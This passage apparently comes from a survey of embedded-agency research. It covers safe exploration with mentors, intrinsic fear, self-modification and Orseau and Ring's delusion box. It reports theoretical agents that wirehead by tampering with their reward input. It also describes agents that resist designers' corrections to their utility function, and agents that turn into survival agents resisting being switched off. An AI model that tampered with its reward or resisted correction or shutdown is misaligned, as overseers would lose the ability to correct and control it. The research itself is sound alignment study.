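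Cohen and colleagues generalise this argument in their "Try Everything" lemma. If a recognisable situation keeps recurring, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will follow every computable plan from that situation, for any finite number of steps, infinitely often. The lemma assumes that the true environment doesn't offer nearly maximal reward forever, because an agent that already had such reward would gain nothing by exploring. As a child, one of the authors wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, but it bothered him that he might be missing out on something enormous.

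Suppose one of these plans has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time the agent tries it. The agent's chance of surviving $n$ attempts is then at most $0.99^n$, which approaches zero as $n$ grows. This bound is 37% for 100 attempts and 0.7% for 500. The resulting theorem covers any event, including the agent's destruction. With probability 1, either the event happens or the agent permanently loses its recurring opportunities to bring it about. The corresponding theorem for weakly optimal agents counts only opportunities that recur with a positive long-run frequency.

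Cohen and colleagues call an agent incapacitated if it survives because it can no longer bring about its own destruction. They reason that even a pen gives a person this ability, so an advanced agent without it would have lost many other abilities too. The word "incapacitated" fits a robot in a padded cell better than one with so many backups that nothing could destroy it. The theorem also sets no time limit, so an agent could leave longer and longer gaps between dangerous experiments and might finish its useful working life before one of them destroyed it.

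This theorem doesn't apply to AIXI, which isn't asymptotically optimal and may stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified agent that can always collect a reward of 1/2. It can also try an action that either gives 0 forever, which the agent initially considers 50% likely, or gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying this action at the first step is worth 0.5875 on average, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries it at step 100 and receives 0, it becomes about 99% sure that the action will never give a reward. Another attempt would then be worth less than 0.46, so the agent stops trying. It may miss higher rewards, but this seems reasonable if exploration can be fatal.

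This supports the commenter's argument about trial and error. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to pull the lever even if it correctly predicted that doing so would almost certainly crush its processor. AIXI, the standard Cartesian agent, could leave the lever alone, depending on its prior and what it has observed.

### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues note that parents try to make a child's surroundings nearly ergodic, so that the child may break an arm but not a neck. They propose an agent, Mentee, that leaves all its exploration to a mentor. The more Mentee expects to learn from the mentor's actions, the more likely it is to let the mentor choose. When Mentee chooses for itself, it takes the action with the highest expected reward. It has only a finite amount to learn, so the probability of asking the mentor falls to zero, and Mentee eventually does at least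 as well as the mentor would.

They tested Mentee on a 10 × 10 grid in which each cell had a 20% chance of being a trap with a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee performed better on average than the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. It asked for help on about 7% of steps. However, Mentee is not guaranteed to be safe when it acts alone, because it might wrongly conclude that a fatal action the mentor never took is harmless.

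Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, reduce this danger by having the agent assume the worst. At each step, the agent takes its most probable hypotheses until their combined probability exceeds a fraction $\beta$, such as 95%. It then chooses the policy with the highest value in the worst of these worlds:

$$\pi^\beta = \arg\max_{\pi} \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}^\beta} V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t}).$$

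Jumping from the cliff is worth 0 to this agent if any hypothesis in the set $\mathcal{M}^\beta$ predicts a reward of 0 forever afterward, whatever the others predict. If even its best policy has a worst-case value of 0, the agent asks the mentor. It does the same if the mentor seems likely to do much better. To judge this, it draws one hypothesis about the world and one about the mentor at random, according to their probabilities.

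Like Mentee, the agent eventually performs at least as well as its mentor and asks with a probability that falls to zero. Cohen and Hutter also prove that it probably never causes a given event for the first time. Let $\mu$ be the true world, and let $\mu_E$ be a world that is identical until the event $E$ happens and gives a reward of 0 forever afterwards. Until $E$ happens, the two worlds make the same predictions, so no evidence can reduce the weight of $\mu_E$ relative to $\mu$. While $\mu_E$ remains in the pessimistic set, every action that would cause $E$ has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent does something else or asks the mentor. The probability that the agent itself ever causes $E$ for the first time is at most

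$$\frac{1-\beta}{w(\mu_E)},$$

where $w(\mu_E)$ is the prior weight of $\mu_E$. If this weight is 1 in 10,000, keeping the probability below 1% requires a $\beta$ above 0.999999.

The agent keeps believing in the danger because it never takes the risk, as AIXI could with the cliff it always avoided. It only has to consider it possible that its rewards will fall to 0, and doesn't need to understand that it is mortal.

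The mentor doesn't need to recognise every danger either, whereas a supervisor with a punishment button does. If the mentor never inhaled Bensinger's odourless gas, a sufficiently pessimistic agent would probably never be the first to do so, even if nobody knew that the gas was dangerous. A mentor is also safer in this respect than a person who watches the agent and blocks fatal moves. Cohen and Hutter point out that such a person might fail to recognise the start of a complicated, disastrous series of actions, even if they would never carry it out themselves.

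The drawback is that the agent also avoids good events that have never happened. A sufficiently pessimistic agent looking for a cure for cancer would presumably never be the first to try a new drug. The agent can still improve on its mentor by choosing among familiar actions. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, a mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action with a reward of 1 and one with a reward of 1/2. In the long run, the agent takes the better action more than half the time, however pessimistic it is.

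Cohen and Hutter assume that the agent's hypotheses include the true world and the mentor's policy, and that the rewards the agent actually receives never fall below some positive minimum. The first assumption is the hardest to satisfy for an agent that is part of its environment. In the safety theorem, the hypotheses are programs with limited running time or memory, and the agent has to compare many of them at every step. A complete simulation of a world that contains the agent's computer would presumably exceed the limit. The mentor reduces the need for trial and error, but the proof still treats the agent as separate from its world. Cohen and Hutter also don't offer a practical algorithm for a powerful agent.

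### Delegating when an action might be fatal

Kosoy's solution to traps is an agent that can choose each action itself or delegate the choice to an advisor. After delegating, it sees what the advisor did and what happened. The advisor must never take an action that leads into a trap, and must take the best long-term action with a probability above some minimum $\varepsilon$. Kosoy calls such an advisor $\varepsilon$-sane, though it can still be very inefficient.

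The agent has a finite list of hypotheses, each describing a possible world and how the advisor behaves in it. At the start of each interval, the agent draws one hypothesis at random according to its probability and plans as if it were true. Before acting, the agent checks whether the advisor might take the same action under every hypothesis still on the list. If some hypothesis predicts that the advisor would never take it, the action might lead to a trap, so the agent delegates to the advisor.

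In the example with actions $a$ and $b$, delegating once is enough. A sane advisor takes $a$ in the first world and $b$ in the second, so when the agent sees the advisor take $a$, it can rule out the world in which $a$ is fatal. It then takes $a$ without help.

This bounds the loss at a finite horizon, which Cohen and Hutter don't do. The agent's effective horizon is $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Kosoy's bound on the total regret grows as the horizon to the power 3/4, and the number of delegations grows as the horizon to the power 1/4. Making the horizon 10,000 times longer therefore multiplies the regret bound by 1,000 and the number of delegations by 10, so the average loss per step shrinks even though the environment contains traps.

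However, the result covers only environments with finitely many states and actions, in which the agent can see the current state. The designers must choose in advance the algorithm's settings for a particular discount factor, and the bounds worsen quickly as the number of hypotheses grows. The agent also discards hypotheses that become too improbable, so there is a small probability that it will discard the true one and take a fatal action without asking.

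### Learning fear from repeated deaths

Agents that can restart after a fatal mistake may still repeat it. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, trace this to forgetting in deep Q-networks, neural networks that estimate the future reward of each action. An agent that has learned to avoid a disaster stops producing new examples of it. As old examples drop out of the training data, the network's estimates drift until the agent makes the same mistake again. Lipton and colleagues compare this to a self-driving car that must occasionally hit pedestrians to remember to avoid them. Large penalties don't solve the problem, because the examples that contain them also drop out of the training data.

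Their remedy, intrinsic fear, adds a second network that estimates the probability of an imminent catastrophe. After each catastrophe, the program stores the last few states before it as examples of danger and never deletes them. It stores earlier states, and those from episodes without a catastrophe, as examples of safety. The fear network trains on equal numbers of both. When the agent moves to a new state $s'$, the program adjusts its reward estimate towards

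$$y = r + \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - \lambda F(s').$$

Here $Q$ is the estimated future reward, $F$ is the estimated probability of a catastrophe and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. If the episode ends, the target is $r - \lambda$.

Lipton and colleagues first tested the method on a simple game, Adventure Seeker. A player on a hill earns more the higher it stands but dies if it goes over the edge. A standard network quickly learned to stay safe, but with further training it began walking right regardless of its position. Every agent with intrinsic fear stopped dying within 14 runs. In another game, Cart-Pole, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. With only five stored danger states, the fear network sometimes predicted danger too late for the agent to save the pole, so the researchers increased the number to 20. Replaying catastrophes more often without a fear network didn't help.

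They also tried three Atari games, counting every lost life as a catastrophe. Agents with intrinsic fear scored higher than the standard agent in all three. They died less often in Asteroids, but about as often in Seaquest. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, the standard agent never scored in the time available, while the agent with intrinsic fear learned quickly.

Lipton and colleagues prove that if the best policy enters danger with a probability of at most $\epsilon$, an agent trained with the penalty gets an average reward at most $\lambda\epsilon$ below the best possible. The proof assumes rewards between 0 and 1 and an accurate fear network. With the Atari setting of $\lambda = 0.5$ and an $\epsilon$ of 1%, the loss is at most 0.005. For a mountain rescuer that has to spend 30% of its time at the edge of a cliff, the bound is 0.15, so the guarantee is much weaker.

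The method requires only that somebody can recognise a catastrophe after it has happened, but a robot with one body cannot use its own fatal fall as a training example. Fourteen runs of Adventure Seeker could destroy up to fourteen robots. The 2026 methods in *Arrive and Survive* also learn from failures during training, so they have the same limitation. A robot could instead learn from recordings of other robots' accidents, if its designers could obtain them.

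Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, move in this direction by showing a fear network examples before the agent has died. They recorded 38 three-step sequences that approached a fatal situation and 38 that did not. The agent received a penalty whenever its last three views resembled the dangerous sequences closely enough. They tested the method in Sidewalk, a simulated street scene where episodes last at most 150 steps and stepping into the road ends the episode without any penalty from the environment.

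The penalty lengthened episodes modestly when a weak or moderate resemblance was enough to trigger it, from an average of 115 steps without fear to 129 or 135. When the penalty required a very close match, the average fell to 108. An earlier method that compared single images produced a small penalty at almost every step, which gave the agent a reason to end the episode, and the average was only 61. None of the agents reached the goal often. Their average reward from the task was at most 0.001, compared with 0.769 for an existing method that started from a known optimal policy.

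Sanchez and colleagues describe their method as a step towards learning within a single life. Their agents still trained for 1,000 episodes and could die in any of them, and the people who recorded the examples already knew the road was fatal.

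## Agents whose program the environment can read and rewrite

A robot can learn to stay off a road without learning that a car would damage the program that chooses its actions. AIXI's formula assumes that this program never changes. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring dropped this assumption in a series of papers, beginning in 2011, that put more and more of the agent inside its environment. The environment can only read the agent's program in their earliest model, but it also runs the program in the last one.

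### The Simpleton Gambit

*Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2011) studies variants of AIXI that can modify their own code. Because the environment can read the code, it can reward the agent for being a particular kind of program. Orseau and Ring use this to construct an offer they call the Simpleton Gambit. The agent can get a larger reward than it could earn in any other way, but only by changing itself so that it can never again do anything except some default action (LessWrong, *Simpleton Gambit*). An agent that maximises utility would accept. If it is mistaken about the offer, it ends up with very little and cannot undo the change.

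Suppose an agent earns 0.5 per step, which is worth 5 in total with a discount factor of 0.9. As a simpleton, it would receive 1 per step, or 10 in total, if the offer is genuine, and nothing if it isn't. Accepting is therefore worth $10p$, where $p$ is the probability that the offer is genuine, so the agent should accept only if $p$ is above 1/2.

A Cartesian agent, by contrast, assumes that it will still choose its own actions after the change, so it expects to go back to earning 0.5 per step if the offer proves false. It values accepting at about $10p + 5(1-p)$, which is more than 5 whenever $p$ is above 0, so it would give up its intelligence even for an offer it thought had a 1% chance of being genuine.

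Orseau and Ring compare four types of agent, which differ mainly in their utility functions. A reinforcement-learning agent's utility is its latest reward. A goal-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 when it reaches its goal, which it can do only once, and it prefers to reach the goal early. A prediction-seeking agent gets 1 whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. A knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many possible environments as it can.

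These definitions suggest that the reinforcement learner would accept the offer if it is confident enough of the reward. The goal-seeking agent does not value reward, but it should accept if becoming a simpleton would achieve its goal sooner than its own efforts would, since it would not need its intelligence afterwards. The prediction-seeking agent should accept in exchange for a long run of easily predicted observations. The knowledge-seeking agent would learn nothing from such observations, so it should accept only if the environment offers information that the agent could not discover by continuing to choose its own actions.

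### When an agent can safely rewrite itself

An agent might also damage its program when nobody offers it anything. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan et al., 2016) counts any action that alters the agent's later choices as a self-modification. One example is a Mars rover that runs into a rock and damages its computer, which is close to the anvil problem. In the paper's model, one part of every action affects the world, and the other selects the policy $\pi_{t+1}$ that will choose the next action. The agent can also replace its utility function, which changes its policy indirectly.

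Everitt and colleagues define three agents, which calculate the value of an action as follows:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{hedonistic:}\quad & \mathbb{E}\left[u_{t+1} + \gamma V^{\pi}\right]\\
\text{ignorant:}\quad & \mathbb{E}\left[u_{t} + \gamma V^{\pi}\right]\\
\text{realistic:}\quad & \mathbb{E}\left[u_{t} + \gamma V^{\pi_{t+1}}\right]
\end{aligned}$$

Here $u_t$ is the agent's present utility function, $u_{t+1}$ is the one it will have after the action, and $V$ is the value of what follows. The hedonistic agent judges the future by whatever utility function it will have then. The ignorant agent uses its present utility function but assumes that its present policy $\pi$ will keep choosing its actions. The realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but works out what its new policy would do.

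Their example is a chess program that enters its moves as text. Because of a bug, it can also enter a command that makes its utility 1 whatever happens on the board. Suppose it earns an average of 0.5 per move by playing properly, but only 0.1 after entering the command, because it no longer cares which moves it makes. With a discount factor of 0.9, the three agents value their future moves like this:

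| Agent | Leaving its utility function alone | Setting its utility to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | 5 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent enters the command. Everitt and colleagues warn that in the worst case it would then care only about surviving to enjoy its new utility, and could be hard to stop. It might instead not care whether anyone shuts it down.

The ignorant agent is indifferent to how it is modified. Everitt and colleagues prove in Theorem 15 that it assigns the same value to two plans that differ only in how they modify the agent, so it may wreck its own circuits by accident. They note that agents built on a dualistic view of the world, in which actions can never affect the agent itself, are typically ignorant in this sense. The theorem supports a weaker claim than Yudkowsky's prediction about the anvil, since the agent has no reason to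 avoid or seek the damage.

By Theorem 16, if the realistic agent's first policy is optimal, every policy it later adopts acts just as well by the standard of its original utility function. If a new policy would act worse than the old one after some percept that might come next, adopting it would have a lower expected value than keeping the old one, so an optimal agent wouldn't adopt it. The theorem covers only situations that the agent's own choices lead to, so a new policy might still act badly in situations the agent never reaches.

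This theorem does not cover the Simpleton Gambit, because Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent's percepts do not depend on how it has modified itself, whereas the gambit rewards the agent for a modification. A realistic agent would presumably accept a genuine offer, because its reward would rise by its present standard. It protects its intelligence only as a means of protecting its expected utility.

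The model also assumes that the agent already knows which actions will modify it and how. Everitt and colleagues want future work to let the agent learn this instead, which brings back the difficulty of learning about fatal actions. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) questions whether agents embedded in their environment have the same incentive to preserve their goals.

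*Problems of self reference in self improving space time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) uses a model similar to Orseau and Ring's to study agents that approve a self-modification only if they can prove something about it. If the agent's logic is too powerful when applied to itself, it becomes inconsistent, and the agent may approve obviously bad changes. If the logic is too weak, the agent cannot approve even obviously good ones.

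Realistic agents have practical drawbacks too. They will resist their designers' attempts to correct mistakes in the original utility function. They may also remove their own tendency to explore, because exploration usually lowers expected utility in the short run. The theorem does not cover changes that others make to the agent.

### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau first study an agent that has a fixed program and controls its own inputs, then let the environment read and rewrite the agent's code. For the first setup, they split the environment into an inner environment, where the agent does its work, and a delusion box, through which every observation passes on its way to the agent. At each step, the agent sends an action to the inner environment and a short program to the box. The box may pass the observation on unchanged or replace any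 part of it. The box represents any shortcut that an intelligent agent might find in the real world, such as tampering with the hardware that delivers its reward.

The reinforcement-learning agent programs the box to report a reward of 1, the maximum, at every step. It does so once it is confident enough that the box exists. Let $P$ be the probability it assigns to this, and let $\bar r$ be the average reward it expects to receive per step if the box exists but it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least $P$ per step. Not using it is worth at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$, so the agent uses the box no later than when

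$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

If honest work brings 0.5 per step, the threshold is 2/3.

A goal-seeking agent may need much less confidence to use the box, because it halves the value of its goal for every step of delay. If the box can produce the right observations in three steps, while actually reaching the goal takes ten, the agent uses the box once $P$ exceeds $2^{-7}$, or about 0.8%. The prediction-seeking agent programs the box to output a sequence that is easy to predict.

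The knowledge-seeking agent doesn't use the box consistently. Orseau explained why in an interview with Muehlhauser, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*. An agent can fake a reward, but it cannot learn anything from observations it writes itself, because it already knows what they will be. Orseau also said that the 2011 knowledge-seeking agent works properly only in environments without randomness. In an environment with randomness, it may mistake noise for information and stare forever at a television that isn't tuned to any channel. He said that a later version, which he was developing with Tor Lattimore and Hutter, did not have this defect.

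*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2013) compares the delusion box to the original wireheading experiment of 1954, in which a rat pressed a bar to send current into the reward centre of its brain. Hibbard considers the analogy precise only for reinforcement learners, since the other agents have no reward signal. *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) describes a series of agents between AIXI and full embedding, and identifies wireheading opportunities they could exploit.

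### From reward to survival

An agent with a fixed program has nothing to lose by using the box. Ring and Orseau then store the agent's program in the inner environment. At every step, an external and infinitely fast computer runs whatever program it finds there. The agent proposes a new version of its program as part of each action, and the environment returns the version that will actually run next. The value of taking action $a$ after history $h$ is now

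$$v_t(h,a) = \sum_{o} \rho(o \mid ha)\,\bigl[\,w(t,|h'|)\,u(h') + v_t\bigl(h',\,c(h')\bigr)\bigr].$$

Here $h'$ is the history after the next observation $o$, $\rho$ gives the probability of that observation, $u$ is its utility, and $w$ is the weight the agent gives to utility at that time. $c$ is the program the environment returns, and $c(h')$ is the action that program will choose.

In the version for an agent that cannot change, the last term is a maximum over all actions, as in AIXI's formula. When $c(h')$ replaces that maximum, a fruit-picking robot that expects lightning to fuse its processor calculates that the damaged program will output "wait" in the third cycle. So it assigns a value of 0 to waiting twice and picks the fruit earlier. This lets the agent represent losing its power to choose while still receiving percepts, as long as $\rho$ predicts the change to its program.

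Ring and Orseau use this formula to compare the reinforcement learner with a survival agent, whose utility is 1 at every step when its original program is intact and 0 otherwise. They argue that under certain conditions the two agents behave identically. The conditions are as follows:

- The environment can leave the agent's program as it is or replace it with one particular simpleton, but cannot install anything else.
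- The simpleton always takes the same action, never restores the old program, and makes the delusion box output 0.
- The reinforcement learner can change the reward it receives without losing any information about the inner environment.
- Both agents know the true environment and look equally far ahead.

While its original program is running, the reinforcement learner can make the box report a reward of 1 at every step, and an optimal agent will do so because no reward is higher. If the program has been changed, the simpleton is running instead and the reward is 0. The reinforcement learner therefore receives a utility of 1 in exactly the cases in which the survival agent does. Since the two agents also weight the future in the same way, they rank all plans in the same order.

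The rescue robot, which accepted a 1% risk of death to save a climber, no longer attempts the rescue if it has a delusion box. Suppose the box gives it the maximum reward of 1 per step for 100 steps, and that a fall would turn it into the simpleton. The rescue can't add any reward, so the robot's plans differ only in how long its program is likely to survive. Staying away from the cliff is worth 100, and the 1% risk lowers the value of the rescue to 99, so the robot leaves the climber where he is.

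Ring and Orseau call these circumstances reasonable and expect a learning agent to behave the same way in the limit. They present their results as statements supported by arguments, since not all of them have rigorous proofs. The results may depend most on the reward the agent receives after losing its program. If the delusion box kept reporting a reward of 1 after the simpleton took over, both outcomes would be worth 100 and the agent would have no reason to protect its program. The same would be true if rewards ran from −1 to 0, since the simpleton's constant 0 would then be the highest possible reward. The argument therefore depends on where zero falls in the reward range, which also determined whether Martin and colleagues' agents sought or avoided death.

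The reinforcement learner can keep watching for threats while it receives false reward from the delusion box. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their real observations to use the box, so they can't see threats while using it. Ring and Orseau expect that a goal-seeking agent might first find a safe state, by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, and only then use the box. They also suggest that it might pursue its goal without the box, unless that seemed too dangerous. The prediction-seeking agent has to choose between learning about dangers, which means making some wrong predictions, and predicting perfectly without being able to see those dangers.

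The knowledge-seeking agent also protects its program, because a simpleton wouldn't choose informative actions. Unlike the survival agent, though, it needs more than an intact program. Ring and Orseau illustrate this with a related agent that gets a utility of 1 whenever an observation surprises it. This agent needs its original program to be surprised, but it gets no utility in a safe room where nothing happens, whereas the survival agent gets the maximum there. The knowledge-seeking agent therefore has to keep exploring, though the threat of death makes it more cautious. For this reason, Ring and Orseau suggest that it may be the best design for an artificial general intelligence, but they say little about what it might do to people in order to learn about them.

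A survival agent may stop exploring altogether. Ring and Orseau describe an environment in which one action deletes the agent's program for a single step and then restores it. Once the agent considers this kind of environment likely enough, it never takes that action again. If the action later became harmless, or even necessary for survival, the agent would never find out.

### The anvil once the program is vulnerable

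Orseau told Muehlhauser that an agent in the traditional framework, such as AIXI, can predict that an anvil will destroy its sensors and limbs, leaving it unable to receive input or act. He considers this framework quite safe as long as designers can treat the robot's skull as unbreakable and its brain as unaffected by age, heat or magnetic waves.

Ring and Orseau's reinforcement learner becomes a survival agent only because its program is vulnerable and it also has an unlimited supply of maximum reward that depends on that program. Without a delusion box, the rescue robot values its program for the reward the program can earn, so it still attempts the rescue but avoids an anvil that would earn it nothing. If a designer corrects the agent's view of itself but leaves its reward channel open to tampering, an agent that was careless about the anvil may therefore become one that resists being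 switched off.

The new formula also does not supply the belief that anvils destroy programs. A learner has to get that belief from $\rho$, which may still give the possibility too little weight.

### Memories the environment can alter

An agent with an intact program can still go wrong if something has changed its memory. *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (Orseau and Ring) considers an environment that can rewrite the agent's record of past actions and observations but not its code. The agent at first assumes that its memories are true. A rescue robot that has found a loose ledge may then lose this memory in a fall and confidently go back to the ledge.

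The agent can sometimes prove that its memory is false. If its policy never chooses at random, it can recalculate what it would have done at each point in the record. Only its memory can change in this model, so if the record contains an action that its policy would not have chosen (an off-policy history), the record must be false.

An environment can avoid this kind of detection by deleting the agent's most recent memories. Suppose it lets the agent act normally for ten steps, deletes the last five from the agent's memory, changes the last remaining observation, and repeats the process. After 100 steps, the agent remembers 50. The environment has altered the agent's memory ten times, yet every action in the record is one that the agent would have chosen. The number of undetected changes can therefore grow in proportion to time.

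A reliable watch would reveal the missing steps but would not prevent the environment from substituting false memories of the right length. According to Orseau and Ring, an environment can keep doing this to a reinforcement learner without contradicting its policy. In some environments the agent eventually stops exploring, and its behaviour becomes simple enough for a program to predict, so the environment can write a past consistent with that behaviour. Encrypting the memory wouldn't help in general, because the memory lies inside the environment, which may not let the agent encrypt anything.

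Orseau and Ring argue that the knowledge-seeking agent is again an exception. If an environment could always predict the agent's actions, the agent would leave some actions untried and fail to distinguish worlds that differ only in the results of those actions. Since the agent does learn to distinguish them, the environment can't always predict its actions, and can alter its memory only finitely many times without leaving an inconsistency. They say they have not ruled out some systematic way of turning a true memory into a false one that still fits the agent's policy.

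In the traditional framework, some deterministic policy is always optimal, so AIXI never needs to choose at random. This may no longer hold when the environment can alter the agent's memory. Orseau and Ring construct an environment that resets the agent's memory to the same state after each of the first two steps and records the agent's action in the second. From then on, it gives a reward of 1 only if the agent takes a different action from the recorded one. If the agent repeats the recorded action, the environment gives no reward and resets its memory again. A deterministic agent always takes the same action in the same memory state, so it never receives any reward. If there are two possible actions, an agent that chooses by tossing a coin receives an average reward of 1/2 per step.

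An agent that knows its memory may be false cannot even be sure how many steps it has taken. Orseau and Ring propose that it should ask how likely each possible environment was to produce its present memory state $m$ at any time:

$$\overset{*}{\rho}(m) = \sum_q w_q\,\frac{1}{\Gamma}\sum_{t:\;U(q)_t = m}\gamma_t.$$

This is their formula for the simpler case in which the agent only observes. Environment $q$ has prior weight $w_q$, and the inner sum runs over all steps $t$ at which $q$ produces $m$. Early steps count for more because the weights $\gamma_t$ decline, and dividing by their total $\Gamma$ keeps the probabilities from adding up to more than 1. Suppose that two environments have equal prior weight, and that $\gamma_t$ is 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 for the first three steps. If one environment produces $m$ only at step 1 and the other only at step 3, the agent should give the first environment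 a probability of 80%, and therefore also be 80% sure that it is at step 1.

### An agent that its environment computes

So far, an external computer has always run the agent's program, however badly the environment has damaged the program or its memory. Orseau and Ring's *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* removes this computer in two stages. In the first, a space-embedded agent keeps its code and memory in the environment, which can change both, but the external computer still runs the code. In principle, such an agent can predict that humans will update its program or give it new sensors. Orseau and Ring point out that AIXI and AIXItl can't do this. Neither can Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which rewrites its own code once it has proved that the change is beneficial.

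For a space-time-embedded agent, the environment also does the computing. The agent begins as a block of at most $\tilde l$ bits somewhere in the world, and from then on the world's own laws determine what becomes of it. Orseau and Ring define the best agent as the best initial setting of those bits:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi_1 \in \Pi^{\tilde l}} V(\pi_1), \qquad V(\pi_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi_t} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})\,\bigl[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\bigr].$$

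Here $\pi_t$ is the content of the agent's memory at time $t$, and $\rho$ gives the probability of each possible next content, given what came before. The utility function $u$ assigns a number to the sequence of contents so far, and $\gamma_t$ is the weight of step $t$. The formula has no separate actions or percepts, and it maximizes only over the initial bits. After the start, the agent's choices are part of what the environment computes. Orseau and Ring conclude that the only genuine choice is that of whoever sets the initial bits, such as the programmers, who are themselves part of the environment.

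If an anvil is going to crush the block, $\rho$ gives a high probability to a crushed block, and the formula doesn't include any later decisions by it. This solves the immortality problem for the person comparing possible programs, but it doesn't determine what the winning program believes. The program need not contain the utility function or any model of its own hardware. For example, a program that always moves away from falling objects could win without a concept of death. Orseau and Ring say that the program may or may not reason about itself, depending on what works best in its environment.

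Orseau and Ring illustrate survival by imagining the world as a cellular automaton such as Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules. The agent starts as a square of cells, 100 by 100 if it has 10,000 bits. Part of it is a pattern called its heart, and utility is 1 at every step when the heart is intact and 0 otherwise. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, can destroy the heart. The best initial square is the one whose heart lasts the most steps on average, and they suggest that it may need to learn about its surroundings and react to them intelligently.

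The boundary between the agent and the rest of the grid may soon disappear. The heart could drift away from its original cells, so the utility function has to specify whether a heart that has moved still counts. Designers could instead define utility as the number of live cells in the whole grid. The best square might then destroy itself at once, if its debris grew into a large enough pattern. In this framework, an agent's survival matters only if the utility function assigns value to it or to something the agent must survive to produce.

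Wyeth and Hutter criticise space-time embedded intelligence for assuming too little. It applies to any block of bits in any world, and even a stone can count as an agent that ignores its inputs and always produces the same output. The definition doesn't describe how an agent learns, or which features of a world would allow an agent to protect itself. Orseau and Ring concede that reasoning about actions becomes less explicit, and that "we greatly lack insight into" $\rho$, the universe we live in.

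In his interview with Muehlhauser, Orseau answered the worry that the framework was too general or too hard to use. He said that it was meant to be closer to the real world, not to make theorems easy to prove, and that anyone who found it difficult should blame the real world. This is a fair defence of the definition as a description of the problem. But a programmer who wants to keep a robot away from anvils would have to predict how every possible initial program would fare in the real world, and the definition offers no method for this.

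## An agent that learns from interference with its own actions

A designer who can't predict how every possible program would fare in the world might keep AIXI's formula and try to teach the agent about its hardware. Seeing how electrodes affect behaviour helped people work out that their minds depend on their brains. A Cartesian agent would need similar evidence in its percepts, and that evidence would have to change how it values its own actions.

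### A memory sensor, a mirror and a twin

Xia's transistor scanner would give the agent plenty of data about its hardware. A reader of an earlier post on the subject suggested a more active version, in which an AIXI running on a laptop would notice the laptop, flip one of its bits, see blue and conclude that the laptop produces its experiences. Bensinger thinks AIXI could not draw that conclusion, because no evidence can change the rule that equates its percepts with the output of a program. The reader thought the agent would not need a concept of itself to protect the laptop. Once it found the bit that carries its reward, it would have a reason to keep both the bit and the laptop intact.

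Another commenter objected that this protects only part of the laptop. In AIXI's hypotheses, actions come from outside the world, so the circuits that compute them seem to do nothing except use power, give off heat and possibly short out the circuits that carry the reward. A careful agent would not drop an anvil on the whole machine, but it might remove its own processor. A third participant replied that no program can predict its own output before computing it, so a sensible agent would treat part of itself as a black box and leave it alone. But the agent would have to know which parts are its own, and the commenter worried that the processor would look more dispensable as the agent learned what each circuit does.

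A reader of Bensinger's dialogue proposed giving agents a mirror. Two identical agents would watch themselves wiggle their arms and see a smiley face light up whenever they received a reward, and might then recognise each other. A mirror would teach an agent which movements follow from its outputs. Xia similarly expects AIXI to learn that its actions have little effect when its motor is dead, and so to protect its body. Bensinger replies that the agent would still regard its decisions as separate from the physical causes of its movements. It might expect to keep affecting the world some other way after losing its body. The mirror can't correct this while the machine works properly, because the arm then always does what the agent chose.

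If an anvil destroyed one of the two agents, the objection about twins would apply again, since the survivor would receive only one more percept. People do learn from what happens to others. Bensinger gives the example of a hallucinogen he has never tried. He could study its effects on other people's brains and, because he thinks he is like those people, predict its effects on him. AIXI could predict the other people's reactions just as well, but it has no reason to apply that prediction to itself.

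The objection is correct but proves less than it seems to, because AIXI learns everything from percepts. An AIXI agent that sees its twin crushed should give more weight to programs in which crushed machines stop moving their arms, but it still lacks evidence that its own actions depend on such a machine. It could get that evidence if it chose one action and its body performed another.

### Actions the agent did not choose

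Cole Wyeth calls this kind of interference action corruption. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021) defines a general decision process in which it can happen. The process has the usual states, actions and rewards, plus a probability $P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$ that the environment executes action $a$ in state $s$ when the agent's policy is $\pi$. The agent's own policy is the virtual policy, and the resulting behaviour is the empirical policy. The definition covers both a robot whose safety software allows only certain actions in each state and one with an electrode in its processor.

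Wyeth became interested in such cases through a disagreement with Hutter, who had always insisted that AIXI would not drop the anvil. Wyeth asked whether AIXI could learn from electrodes, as people have, that its thinking is physical. They disagreed for some time before discovering that they had slightly different definitions of what AIXI does after an off-policy history, which contains actions AIXI would not have chosen.

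AIXI's definition doesn't determine what the agent does after a history that its own policy could never produce. AIXI picks the policy with the highest expected reward, and a policy's instructions for such histories don't affect that expectation. Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge in a footnote that the usual rule for choosing the best action can technically be ignored after these off-policy histories.

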